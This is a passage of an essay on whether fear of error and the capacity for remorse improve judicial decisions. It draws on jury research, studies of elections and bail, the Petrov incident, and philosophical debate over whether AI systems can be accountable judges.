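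Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, was harsher in *Convictions*, published in The New Republic. He asks why a rule meant to ease jurors' fear of hell appeared more than five centuries after the ordeal ended, when that fear was fading. He also thinks Whitman undermines his own argument by claiming that everyone usually knew who was guilty, because jurors without doubts would have needed no comfort. Guilt can be uncertain even when everyone knows who struck the blow, since a man who kills his neighbour with a club may have been aiming at a rabid dog.

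Whitman and Posner also disagree about unanimity. Whitman thinks that requiring all twelve jurors to agree comforted them by spreading the responsibility. Posner answers that it did the opposite, because any one of them could have prevented the conviction. Posner is logically right, but people may still find it easier to do something terrible in a group of twelve.

Posner's most important objection is that the origin of a rule doesn't determine what it is good for now. Few witnesses today expect God to punish them for lying under oath, but the oath still serves as a warning about perjury. Similarly, a rule that began by calming jurors could now protect defendants. This objection is convincing, so Whitman's history of fearful medieval judges can't show whether jurors today should be afraid.

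There is also evidence that the phrase could always help either side. In *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously* (Newman, 2019), the federal judge Jon Newman notes that defence lawyers in the Irish treason trials of 1798 asked for the standard because they thought it would make conviction harder. Some prosecutors of the period wanted it too, because they feared that jurors would otherwise demand proof beyond all doubt. Both could have been right, since the instruction might make a terrified juror more willing to convict and a careless one less willing. Either effect depends on jurors understanding the instruction. Buisman (2024), who accepts Whitman's history, argues that the standard fails to protect defendants when judges leave it undefined.

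### Fear and trembling about punishment

Samuel Pillsbury (2010) develops a suggestion of Whitman's in *Fear and Trembling in Criminal Judgment*. Pillsbury thinks the "fear and trembling" of early jurors might be useful in the United States today, where courts impose long prison terms that statutes often make mandatory.

Pillsbury is concerned with how severely courts punish people as well as whether they have the right person. Fear seems more appropriate when deciding severity, because no further evidence can prove that someone deserves forty years instead of ten. But under mandatory sentences, hardly anyone is in a position to feel it. The legislators who set the sentence never meet the defendant, the judge has no choice about it, and jurors in non-capital cases usually aren't told what it will be. All of them can say, as Augustine did, that it is the law that punishes. Fear could affect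 the sentence only if someone regained a choice about it. If jurors regained that choice simply by learning the sentence, some might do what Whitman's jurors did and acquit people they believed were guilty.

### *Caldwell v. Mississippi*

Death penalty cases are different because American jurors often help choose the sentence. After a Mississippi jury convicted Bobby Caldwell of killing a grocery store owner during a robbery, his lawyers told the jurors that his life was in their hands and called this "an awesome responsibility". The prosecutor called this unfair, because "your decision is not the final decision" and the state's supreme court would automatically review it. The trial judge agreed with him in front of the jury. The jurors chose death, and the state's supreme court split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

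In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that such a sentence cannot rest on a decision by jurors who have been led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Appeal judges work from a written record and presume that the jury was right, so if jurors leave the decision to them, a man may be executed without anyone having decided that he should be. Jurors who aren't convinced that he deserves death might vote for it anyway to express their disapproval, trusting a higher court to correct them. The higher court reviews only death sentences, so jurors can hand over the decision only by choosing death. Marshall added that people facing such an uncomfortable choice will find it attractive to leave the decision to someone else.

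The prosecutor had offered the jurors moral comfort, in Whitman's sense, and the Court held that this comfort made their decision unreliable. This is probably the best legal support for the idea that people who judge must feel the seriousness of what they do. But Marshall's reasons mostly concern what jurors believe. A juror who knew the decision was hers and made it calmly would avoid every danger he lists. The Court's phrase "truly awesome responsibility" does suggest some feeling. The Court said it had always assumed that capital jurors recognise this responsibility, and it took for granted that those who do will decide with due regard for the consequences.

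The decision is also narrow, because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the majority, objected only that the prosecutor had misled the jury. She thought accurate information about appeals would be allowed. In 1994 the Court upheld an Oklahoma death sentence by five votes to four, although the jurors had heard that the defendant was already under sentence of death for another murder. An appeal court later overturned that earlier sentence. O'Connor accepted that such information might lessen jurors' sense of responsibility, but she didn't think this made it unconstitutional. American law therefore forbids the state to mislead jurors about their responsibility, but it doesn't require jurors to feel responsible.

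### What capital jurors said

The Capital Jury Project, which began in 1990, tested the Court's assumption by interviewing people who had served on these juries. Its researchers eventually spoke to 1,198 jurors from 353 trials (Foglia, 2023). In *Where's the Buck?*, the law professor Joseph Hoffmann (1995) reports what jurors in Indiana told the researchers.

Almost all of these jurors were uncomfortable at first about deciding whether someone should die. The members of one jury began deliberations by crying in each other's arms. This discomfort is evidence against Posner's claim that only factual doubt troubles jurors, because these jurors had already found the defendants guilty. Most of them overcame their discomfort fairly quickly, but on a typical jury between one and four, whom Hoffmann calls "responsibility holdouts", wanted more time. They weren't necessarily against a death sentence.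 Other jurors called one woman "spineless" and "gutless", though she said she had never called a death sentence inappropriate and only wanted to be sure she had considered everything.

At the time, an Indiana jury only recommended a sentence, and the judge could overrule it. Jurors remembered this instruction vividly, and the majority used it to persuade holdouts. One woman insisted in her interview that the choice had never been hers, although she had recommended death and the judge had imposed it. Jurors also told each other that the law required a death sentence, although the Supreme Court has ruled out mandatory death sentences. They had independently arrived at something close to Augustine's formula.

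In one case, a woman wouldn't convict because she was afraid of being responsible for putting someone to death. The others went over the judge's instructions with her until she agreed that the man was guilty, but she still refused to take part in sentencing him to death, so the jury recommended life in prison. The judge sentenced him to death anyway. Another juror said that she would never have voted guilty if she had expected to recommend death. The jury's recommendation made it easier for the first woman to convict, much as the reasonable doubt instruction did for Whitman's jurors.

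Jurors could also take comfort from facts that proved nothing about the case. After another jury recommended death, the judge told them that the defendant was already serving a hundred years for a different murder. One juror said that all the guilt they might have been feeling was gone. The court had kept the earlier sentence from them during the trial so that they would judge him fairly on the evidence.

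These are selected quotations, so they don't show how common each attitude was. In the project's early findings, eight out of ten jurors gave the main responsibility for a death sentence to the defendant or to the law. These are very different answers. A juror can reasonably think that a murderer is chiefly responsible for his own punishment and still accept that the jury chose it. Jurors who hold the law responsible are more worrying, since they may not realise that they had a choice. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Misunderstandings by Jurors Undermines Constitutionality of Death Penalty* summarises a later study by William Bowers and others, which found that capital jurors often made this mistake.

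It is harder to say whether feeling responsible changes the sentence, and Hoffmann doesn't claim that his interviews answer this. In the same issue of the *Indiana Law Journal*, the psychologist Steven Sherman argued that jurors who feel more responsible should be less likely to choose death, because people avoid choices with terrible consequences when they can't blame anyone else. One holdout did win over his jury by asking whether they would throw the switch themselves, but Sherman based his argument on general psychology, not on a comparison of verdicts. Another juror, who had wanted a death sentence, called his jury's life recommendation "kind of a cop out" because it meant nobody had to have the decision on their conscience. If he was right, fear led that jury to avoid the sentence it thought was deserved.

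Most of the jurors interviewed felt the weight of their decisions but then looked for ways to stop feeling it. One Indiana juror knew that judges usually follow the jury's recommendation, but thinking of her decision as only a recommendation still relieved some of her guilt. These interviews complicate the assumption that people will feel the weight of their judgements just because they are human. Hoffmann wants judges to tell every capital jury, in strong language, that nobody can take the responsibility away from them, though he admits that no research shows how best to make jurors feel responsible.

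## Does fear of being wrong make decision-makers more careful?

Many of the capital jurors in Indiana were afraid of deciding wrongly, and they dealt with the fear by telling each other that the decision was somebody else's. Fear of error would be more useful if it made people examine the evidence more closely. A frightened judge can also seem careful while only avoiding one kind of mistake by making more of another, as when a judge jails everyone, including people who pose no danger, to be sure of never releasing a dangerous person.

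### How sure is sure enough?

Some simple algebra separates these effects. Suppose a judge thinks that the probability of a defendant's guilt is p. Call the cost of convicting an innocent person C1 and the cost of acquitting a guilty one C2, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the judge convicts, the defendant is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the judge acquits, the expected cost is p × C2. Convicting is the better choice when

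(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the judge should act. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is roughly the standard in civil cases. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. (The accused in the film *Mercy* has to get his guilt score down to 92%, which implies a ratio of 11.5 to one. Whatever is wrong with Judge Maddox, it isn't the threshold.)

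Chakravarti's two jurors, each 90% sure for different reasons, would both fall just short of Blackstone's threshold if they had to vote immediately. But the juror who might learn something by going over the witness's story again could wait instead. More evidence is worth having whenever it could move the probability across the threshold, so someone who decided purely by calculation could also have a reason to keep talking.

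### A judge who fears the headline

The same formula works for bail, where the judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Suppose that jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. The judge should then detain a defendant only if the risk of a crime is above 4/5.

Now suppose the judge is afraid of what the newspapers will write if a released defendant hurts somebody. For her personally, a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so her threshold falls to 1/5, or 0.2. A defendant with a 40% risk comes before her:

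| Whose costs | Wrongful detention | Wrongful release | Threshold | Expected cost of detaining him | Expected cost of releasing him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| The judge's own | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |

She jails him, although by the public's weighting this is six times as bad as letting him go. If she sees ten defendants like him, she will jail all ten, including the six who would have done nothing wrong. She may still be careful in the ordinary sense, in that she may have read the whole file and her estimate of 40% may be exactly right, but her fear has changed how she acts on that estimate.

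A judge deciding whether to release a defendant is more afraid of the mistake that people can see, which isn't necessarily the worse one. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, there is a victim and a record of her decision, but if she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out, including her. Fear of error can also favour the defendant, as it did among Whitman's jurors.

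### Thinking harder or playing safe

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers illustrate the same problem with three imaginary intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones don't, so all three will make mistakes. One analyst accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm, another treats the two errors as equally bad, and the third accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss. They make different mistakes, but none is a better analyst than the others. Tetlock and Mellers give as an extreme case the view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. By the formula, a threshold of 0.01 means treating a miss as 99 times as bad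 as a false alarm.

They conclude that holding analysts accountable can only change the mix of errors unless it changes what information the analysts use or how they use it. We can therefore test whether fear makes judges more careful by checking whether they become better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones, and not just harsher or more lenient with everybody.

Psychologists have mostly studied accountability rather than fear. They tell some people in an experiment that they will have to justify their answers. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared more about how they decided than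 what they decided. Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

People seem to look for the easiest way to satisfy whoever will question them. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment that tested three such strategies. The theory behind it predicts that people who know their audience's views will move towards them. If they have already committed to a position, they will put their effort into defending it. They will criticise their own thinking only if they don't know the audience's views and have no earlier position to protect, because then they have to prepare for objections from any direction.

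Accountability can improve judgement under good conditions. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people's confidence more closely matched how often they were right, and others in which they paid more attention to evidence against their own view. But they also cite experiments in which accountable people kept putting money into failing projects, or gave more weight to details that proved very little. The last result is worrying for courts, because a judge who is anxious to overlook nothing may use facts about a defendant that she ought to ignore.

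Judges work under a mixture of these conditions. A trial judge who doesn't know which appeal judges will review her ruling is in something like the position that encourages care, at least until she announces it. After that she has a decision to defend. If she has to face voters, she has a good idea of what they think. In American surveys from 1972 to 2006, about 83% of people said their local courts were not harsh enough with criminals.

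Even when accountability restrains a bias, the restraint may not last. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes research by Brittany Solomon, Cindy Muir and Matthew Hall on company managers, chief executives and US Supreme Court justices. People who had suppressed a bias because they expected to answer for the decision tended to regret it, and to decide a similar case the other way when the pressure was lower. Some of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios and from managers' memories. Still, it suggests that people who suppress a bias because someone is watching don't necessarily make a habit of it.

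### Sentencing before an election

Elections let researchers compare the same judges under more and less pressure. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there serve for ten years after being elected, then face a yes-or-no vote without an opponent. Judges rarely lose these votes, so they may have little reason to worry.

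Judges seem to worry about re-election. A judge about to face the vote gave longer sentences than one who had just won a new term, by 24% to 37% of the median sentence, which was about a year. Huber and Gordon estimate that approaching elections added 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison in the cases they studied alone.

Their explanation is that voters know almost nothing about judges, so one notorious case can decide how they vote, and in nearly all of these cases the judge seemed too lenient. Nearly every prisoner complains that the sentence is too long, so a justified complaint attracts little notice, and wrongful punishments usually come to light years later. But victims' families, police unions and reporters all have reasons to publicise a short sentence. In 1986, for instance, a Chicago judge lost an election after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

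Huber and Gordon found that even the most punitive judges in their data became harsher by an estimated two and a half months or more as the election approached. If judges were just giving voters what they wanted, those already harsher than their voters should have softened instead. In moderate and conservative districts, though, Huber and Gordon couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, perhaps because judges there were already sentencing harshly enough to be safe.

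Voters also may not have wanted what the judges thought they wanted. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment by Julian Roberts and John Edwards in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer people did after reading a fuller account of the court proceedings. A judge who fears voters may therefore be responding to opinions based on the less informative account of a case.

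Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges face election every four years and may have opponents. In the 18,447 assault, murder, rape and robbery cases they studied, sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. Judges also went above the range in the state's sentencing guidelines 50% more often.

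Several checks make explanations other than the election unlikely. Sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers seldom cover, didn't follow the cycle, nor did sentences in neighboring Oregon, where judges' elections fall at different times. Sentences from judges who were about to retire showed no cycle either. This check is the most useful for the argument about fear, because these judges presumably cared as much as ever about victims and defendants and had lost only the fear for their own jobs.

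In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2019) applied the same method to ten states and found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. They ruled out cycles in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky, while the results from Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. They found no sign of harsher sentences in Virginia, where the legislature reappoints judges. The best predictor of cycles was how competitive a state's judicial elections were, so judges with little to fear from elections apparently don't change their sentences. Only about 10% of elections in Minnesota had a challenger, compared with 32% in Washington.

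Prosecutors behave similarly. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that an election year raises prison admissions by about as much as replacing a typical district attorney with one who is harsher than 80% of those in the state. The effect was larger when someone ran against the incumbent, and it shrank between 1986 and 2006 as the American public became less punitive. We would expect this decline if officials fear whichever mistake the public is likely to blame them for.

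The longer sentences may have been the right ones, since judges may be too lenient for most of their terms and elections may correct them. But the fear made judges less consistent. Two similar defendants got different sentences because of the date of the judge's next election, which has no bearing on how serious a robbery is.

### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to reduce the chance of a lawsuit. In 2005 David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, such as surgery and obstetrics, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. However, doctors who dislike malpractice law have a motive to say they practise it, and a test ordered out of fear may still find a medical problem.

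Two studies examined what happens to patients when doctors have less to fear from lawsuits. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that had limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial difference in deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a cleaner comparison in American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers can't sue over their treatment but their families can. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, and the researchers couldn't detect any harm to those patients.

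The size of the effect is disputed. In a 2019 study of states that had capped malpractice damages, Ali Moghtaderi, Steven Farmer and Bernard Black found no fall in Medicare's hospital spending and a small rise in its spending on doctors' services. But if fear of lawsuits made doctors better at diagnosis, patients who couldn't sue should have done noticeably worse. Frakes and Gruber's results suggest that the fear mostly led to extra tests.

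### What the New York bail data can show

Bail judges' mistakes are hard to count because researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. So if an algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, researchers can't tell from the records whether the recommendation is right.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved the problem that no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to predict risk from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. New York assigns cases to bail judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was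 known. They then had the algorithm select the riskiest of them for jail until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would, and compared its results with the stricter judge's.

The algorithm did better. In one simulation, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any more crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.) These figures partly depend on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released, so they are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

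Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. Stricter judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk, not just the next most dangerous after those whom lenient judges jailed. In Tetlock and Mellers's terms, stricter judges had a different threshold but were no better at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

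This also means that fear of headlines can't be the whole problem. A judge who assessed risk well but was terrified of releasing anyone would jail too many people, but would still jail the most dangerous first. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that people, including experienced judges, find this kind of prediction extremely hard. In a later paper on the same city, which Courthouse News reported, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. He looked for decisions that no consistent weighting of the two errors, wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing, could explain, so these judges weren't simply more afraid of one error than the other.

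Fear may still have contributed to the mistakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in 2019 that the New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were too harsh on low-risk people accused of something serious and too lenient on high-risk people accused of something minor. A simple misjudgement could cause this, but a judge worried about news coverage might do the same, because the charge is the first thing a reporter would mention.

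Judges have the same gap in their knowledge as the researchers, so a judge can learn over years on the bench to fear releasing people without ever learning to fear jailing them.

### Fear for somebody else

Defenders of uneasy judges can fairly reply that all this evidence concerns decision-makers' fear for themselves, caused by elections and lawsuits, whereas Chakravarti wants jurors to fear for the defendant. A judge who rereads a file to protect herself can stop once she has read enough to avoid blame, but one who fears for the defendant has to continue until more reading wouldn't change her answer.

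This reply is right about the elections and the lawsuits, and the evidence from retiring judges in Washington supports it. They had no career to protect, but they didn't become harsher, so whatever still motivated them was enough to keep their sentences steady. Lerner and Tetlock's review may also support the reply. An informed audience whose views are unknown, and which cares about how people reached their answer, is a little like Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Perhaps a judge with a demanding conscience imagines having to answer to that audience.

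But fear for others can also move the threshold. A bail judge who dreads harming the defendant in front of her may release too many people, because anyone a defendant might harm is a stranger who hasn't been harmed yet. If she has just met the victim of an earlier defendant, she may jail too many. To avoid both errors, she would have to dread each in proportion to how bad it is. The proportions would then set the threshold, and she could get them from the formula or a statute without dreading anything.

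A formula might not give a judge the motive to keep reading the evidence. That is the best argument for conscientious fear, since a correct threshold is useless to a judge who hasn't bothered to estimate the risk. The argument is mostly untested, though. Researchers have compared judges who face voters with judges who don't, and doctors whose patients can sue with doctors whose patients can't, but neither comparison shows whether judges who dread harming others assess the evidence more accurately than calm judges with a strong sense of duty.

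### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

People who want humans to make grave decisions often mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes his night on duty on 26 September 1983 at a command centre near Moscow, where computers used satellite data to detect American missile launches. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and the system reported with "high reliability" that the United States had fired a missile, then several more. Petrov's team began to panic. He telephoned his commanders and told them it was a false alarm, although he didn't know for certain. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

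Fear for himself is a poor explanation. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, so the safest course for his career was to do that and let someone else decide. He had plenty of reason to fear for others whichever way he decided. If he called a real attack a false alarm, his country might lose its chance to respond, and if he reported a false alarm as real, he might help to start a nuclear war. Someone who fears both errors still has to work out whether the warning is real.

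Petrov inferred from the evidence that the alarm was false. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and the system was showing five. Ground radar hadn't picked up anything, and he didn't entirely trust the new satellite system. Suppose, for illustration, that on any given night a malfunction was ten times as likely as an attack, and that a malfunction was also ten times as likely as an attack to show just a handful of missiles. The odds would then be a hundred to one that the alarm was false, before he considered the radar evidence.

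According to RFE/RL, Petrov said he didn't want to make a mistake and recalled, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." The feeling may have come first and prompted him to look for reasons, much as Damasio would expect. Or he may have noticed that a five-missile attack made no sense and felt uneasy as a result. We can't tell which from his account, but his reasons would have been just as good coming from a calm officer. His colleagues faced the same danger that night, and fear didn't obviously help them think.

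The stakes were probably also lower than in the legend. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that the alert went automatically to higher command centres and that Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. False alarms were fairly common, and Soviet procedure required several confirmations before a strike, including direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig said. He still thinks Petrov needed courage to contradict a system the military was so proud of.

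Petrov is also famous because he was right. If the five missiles had been real, an officer with the same gut feeling would still have told his commanders to ignore them, and people would not now cite him as an argument for human judgement.

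## Does accountability require the capacity for remorse?

Remorse comes after a wrong decision, whereas fear of error comes before a decision is made. Suppose a judge sitting without a jury believes an eyewitness and sends a man to prison for robbery, and eight years later DNA evidence shows that somebody else did it. The man may want to know why the judge believed the eyewitness. He may want somebody to pay him compensation or lose their job. He may also want the judge to recognise that they did something terrible to him.

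When a judge has convicted an innocent man, people use "accountability" to mean three different things. Answerability is explaining the verdict. Liability to sanction covers damages, dismissal and punishment. Owning the wrong is recognising what one has done to the man, and only this obviously involves remorse. A judge could explain the conviction fully and feel nothing, and a state can compensate the man even if the judge feels no remorse. Anyone who thinks accountability requires remorse therefore has to show either that owning the wrong is an essential part of it or that answerability and sanction also depend on remorse, and philosophers have argued for both.

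### Adam's decision

Sparrow makes the fullest case that owning a decision requires the capacity for remorse. His example is again Adam, who sleeps easily after letting an app decide his comatose father's fate. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. The father has left no instructions. He is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but he has often put his own family first.

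Sparrow starts from the idea that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. He compares Adam, who faces such a dilemma, with Charles, whose car is making a funny noise. Charles can do what a good mechanic recommends without further thought, because anyone competent could solve the problem equally well. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself that he chose sensibly. Sparrow thinks that nobody else can make Adam's choice for him in this way. He still holds that Adam's question has right and wrong answers, so Adam doesn't make a choice right by choosing it.

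Sparrow then argues that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar decision about their own father may have something useful to tell Adam, while the same words printed on a tea towel would be banal. He says that people with moral authority "stand behind" their words, and that the lives they have led give those words weight. A machine has no such life, and no face or tone of voice by which we could tell a serious adviser from a glib one, so he concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish.

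The premise about remorse matters most for judges. According to Sparrow, a decision is someone's own only if we can make sense of their feeling remorse for it. They don't have to feel any, so a callous man's decisions are still his. But for a machine's decisions to be its own, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life, or forgiveness transforming it. We would also have to be able to tell its remorse from a performance of remorse. Sparrow thinks we see such feelings in people's faces and bodies, and that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether its remorse was real. He concludes that machines never make moral decisions of their own, and that the people who design and use them are responsible for what the machines do.

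The earlier premises don't fit judges well. Adam's dilemma belongs to him partly because the patient is his father, but a judge whose father was a party would have to step aside. Some courts assign cases at random, which would make little sense if each case belonged to a particular judge. A judge's authority also comes from the office rather than from the life the judge has led, so a shallow judge's ruling binds litigants as firmly as a wise one's.

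This objection doesn't defeat the premise about remorse. Although the robbery case wasn't the judge's own problem in the way Adam's was, sending an innocent man to prison was the judge's own act, no matter who else might have heard the case.

### What remorse adds to knowing the facts

Sparrow takes much of this from his former teacher, the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. *Evil* (2023), a blog post about Gaita's book *Good and Evil*, quotes Gaita's description of what people feeling remorse typically say: "My God what have I done." Gaita thinks this expresses a pained and bewildered realisation of what the deed means, not an emotional reaction to it. On this view, a judge who couldn't feel remorse might know every fact about the man's eight years in prison and still not fully understand what it means to have wronged him.

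Gaita also says that we can feel remorse only over something that can haunt us. A remorseful murderer is haunted by the particular person he killed, and not just by having broken the rule against killing. The blog's author uses their own divorce to distinguish remorse from regret. They don't regret the end of their first marriage, which was best for both people, but are full of remorse for the pain caused on the way to the divorce.

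The author also doubts that many murderers and rapists are haunted by what they did, and suspects that rape haunts the victim much more often than the rapist. Gaita is describing what remorse is, not how common it is, so this doesn't refute him. But it weakens the case for insisting on human judges, because a judge's capacity for remorse does little for a prisoner if the judge never feels any.

Remorse may also be the wrong word for what a conscientious judge should feel if the eyewitness lied convincingly and the judge weighed everything properly. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that no bystander would, however upset, because he is the one who hit the child. Williams called this agent-regret. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* describes the standard case as one of causal responsibility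 without moral responsibility.

The judge who believed a convincing liar is in the same position as the driver. We would think less of a judge who learned that the DNA test had cleared the man, said that the evidence had looked good at the time, and gave it no more thought. But the judge's reaction doesn't affect whether the trial was fair or what the state owes the man. A decent person who has done harm by accident feels agent-regret, but it is much harder to show that the right to judge depends on it.

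### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021) makes a more general argument in *Moral zombies*. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel guilty. She argues that it couldn't be accountable, and that the same is true of algorithms.

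In Véliz's view, being accountable means recognising other people's claims as reasons. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them, and nothing matters to a thing that can't feel. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain and has no idea what she is complaining about. For an algorithm, Véliz writes, values are at most "items on a list".

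Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She answers that programmers can give a machine only rough substitutes for moral reasons. If they tell it not to make people cry, it won't vaccinate children, and if they add an exception for vaccination, it will fail somewhere else. She also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. Both points fit the software of 2021 better than they fit current language models. Every day, people change a model's answers by arguing with it, and no programmer has to add an exception for vaccination. Better behaviour can't refute her remaining claim, that the machine doesn't care about the reasons it responds to.

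She is more worried that if people treated algorithms as moral agents, the designers and owners could escape blame. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't moral agents.

Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't produce moral agency, since they can be clever and still feel no remorse. Yet courts regularly convict psychopaths and hold them fully accountable under the law. She could reply that psychopaths, unlike machines, know what pain is like. But then accountability would depend on being able to suffer, and remorse would no longer be necessary.

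### Gogoshin's reply

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Dane Gogoshin (2023) answers Sparrow by changing his story. In the new version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is short. He thinks of tossing a coin but finds that flippant. He looks for the person who knew his father best and realises that it is himself. Hal, which knows Adam best, offers to help, and Adam accepts, knowing that he will have to live with the decision whatever happens.

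Gogoshin doesn't think we would criticise this Adam, and that seems right. But this Adam differs from Sparrow's mainly in being distressed and in accepting that the decision is his. The new story shows that taking a machine's advice wasn't the problem in Sparrow's story, but it still has a human being who takes responsibility for the decision. Hal's method also wouldn't suit a court, because a judge isn't supposed to work out what one of the parties would have chosen.

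Gogoshin's other argument is a greater threat to Sparrow's position. She asks what purpose remorse serves. People who imagine how guilty they would feel may choose better, and remorse punishes and reforms those who choose badly. We also tend to trust someone's good will only if we have seen that they can feel remorse. But she points out that most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, rather than ignorance of what is right. A machine might be more likely than a person to follow its own advice. If it could detect what matters morally and act on it, remorse might serve no further purpose. In an earlier paper, *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin argues that blaming and praising people requires only that they be sensitive to blame and praise. However, her description of this sensitivity includes the "sting" of disapproval,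 which sounds like a feeling.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether remorse is only a means to an end. If its point is to prevent the next wrongful conviction, then retraining a model might do it better, since retraining improves every later decision the model makes, while a judge's remorse improves only that judge. Gaita would say that this misses what the man wants. Even if the judge had retired, the man could still want the judge to understand what those eight years were. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the argument about responsible machines to an older disagreement of this kind, about how far responsibility consists in reactive attitudes such as resentment and guilt.

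The man's wish is reasonable, but it isn't obvious that he has a right to its fulfilment. He can demand his release and the reasons for his conviction. Nobody could enforce a demand for remorse, and a judge who apologised only because a court ordered it would not be showing remorse.

### Can a machine give reasons?

Reasons are good or bad whatever their author feels, but Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it is hasty to conclude from this that answerability needs no feeling. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and acting on it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without really meaning them. In another, someone trains a parrot to squawk "That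 is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as one could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything.

Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems are like the parrot. If a machine can't be responsible for what it does, it can't be responsible for what it asserts, so its output gives us no reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap. If they are right, an AI judge could write a flawless judgment without giving the losing side any reasons.

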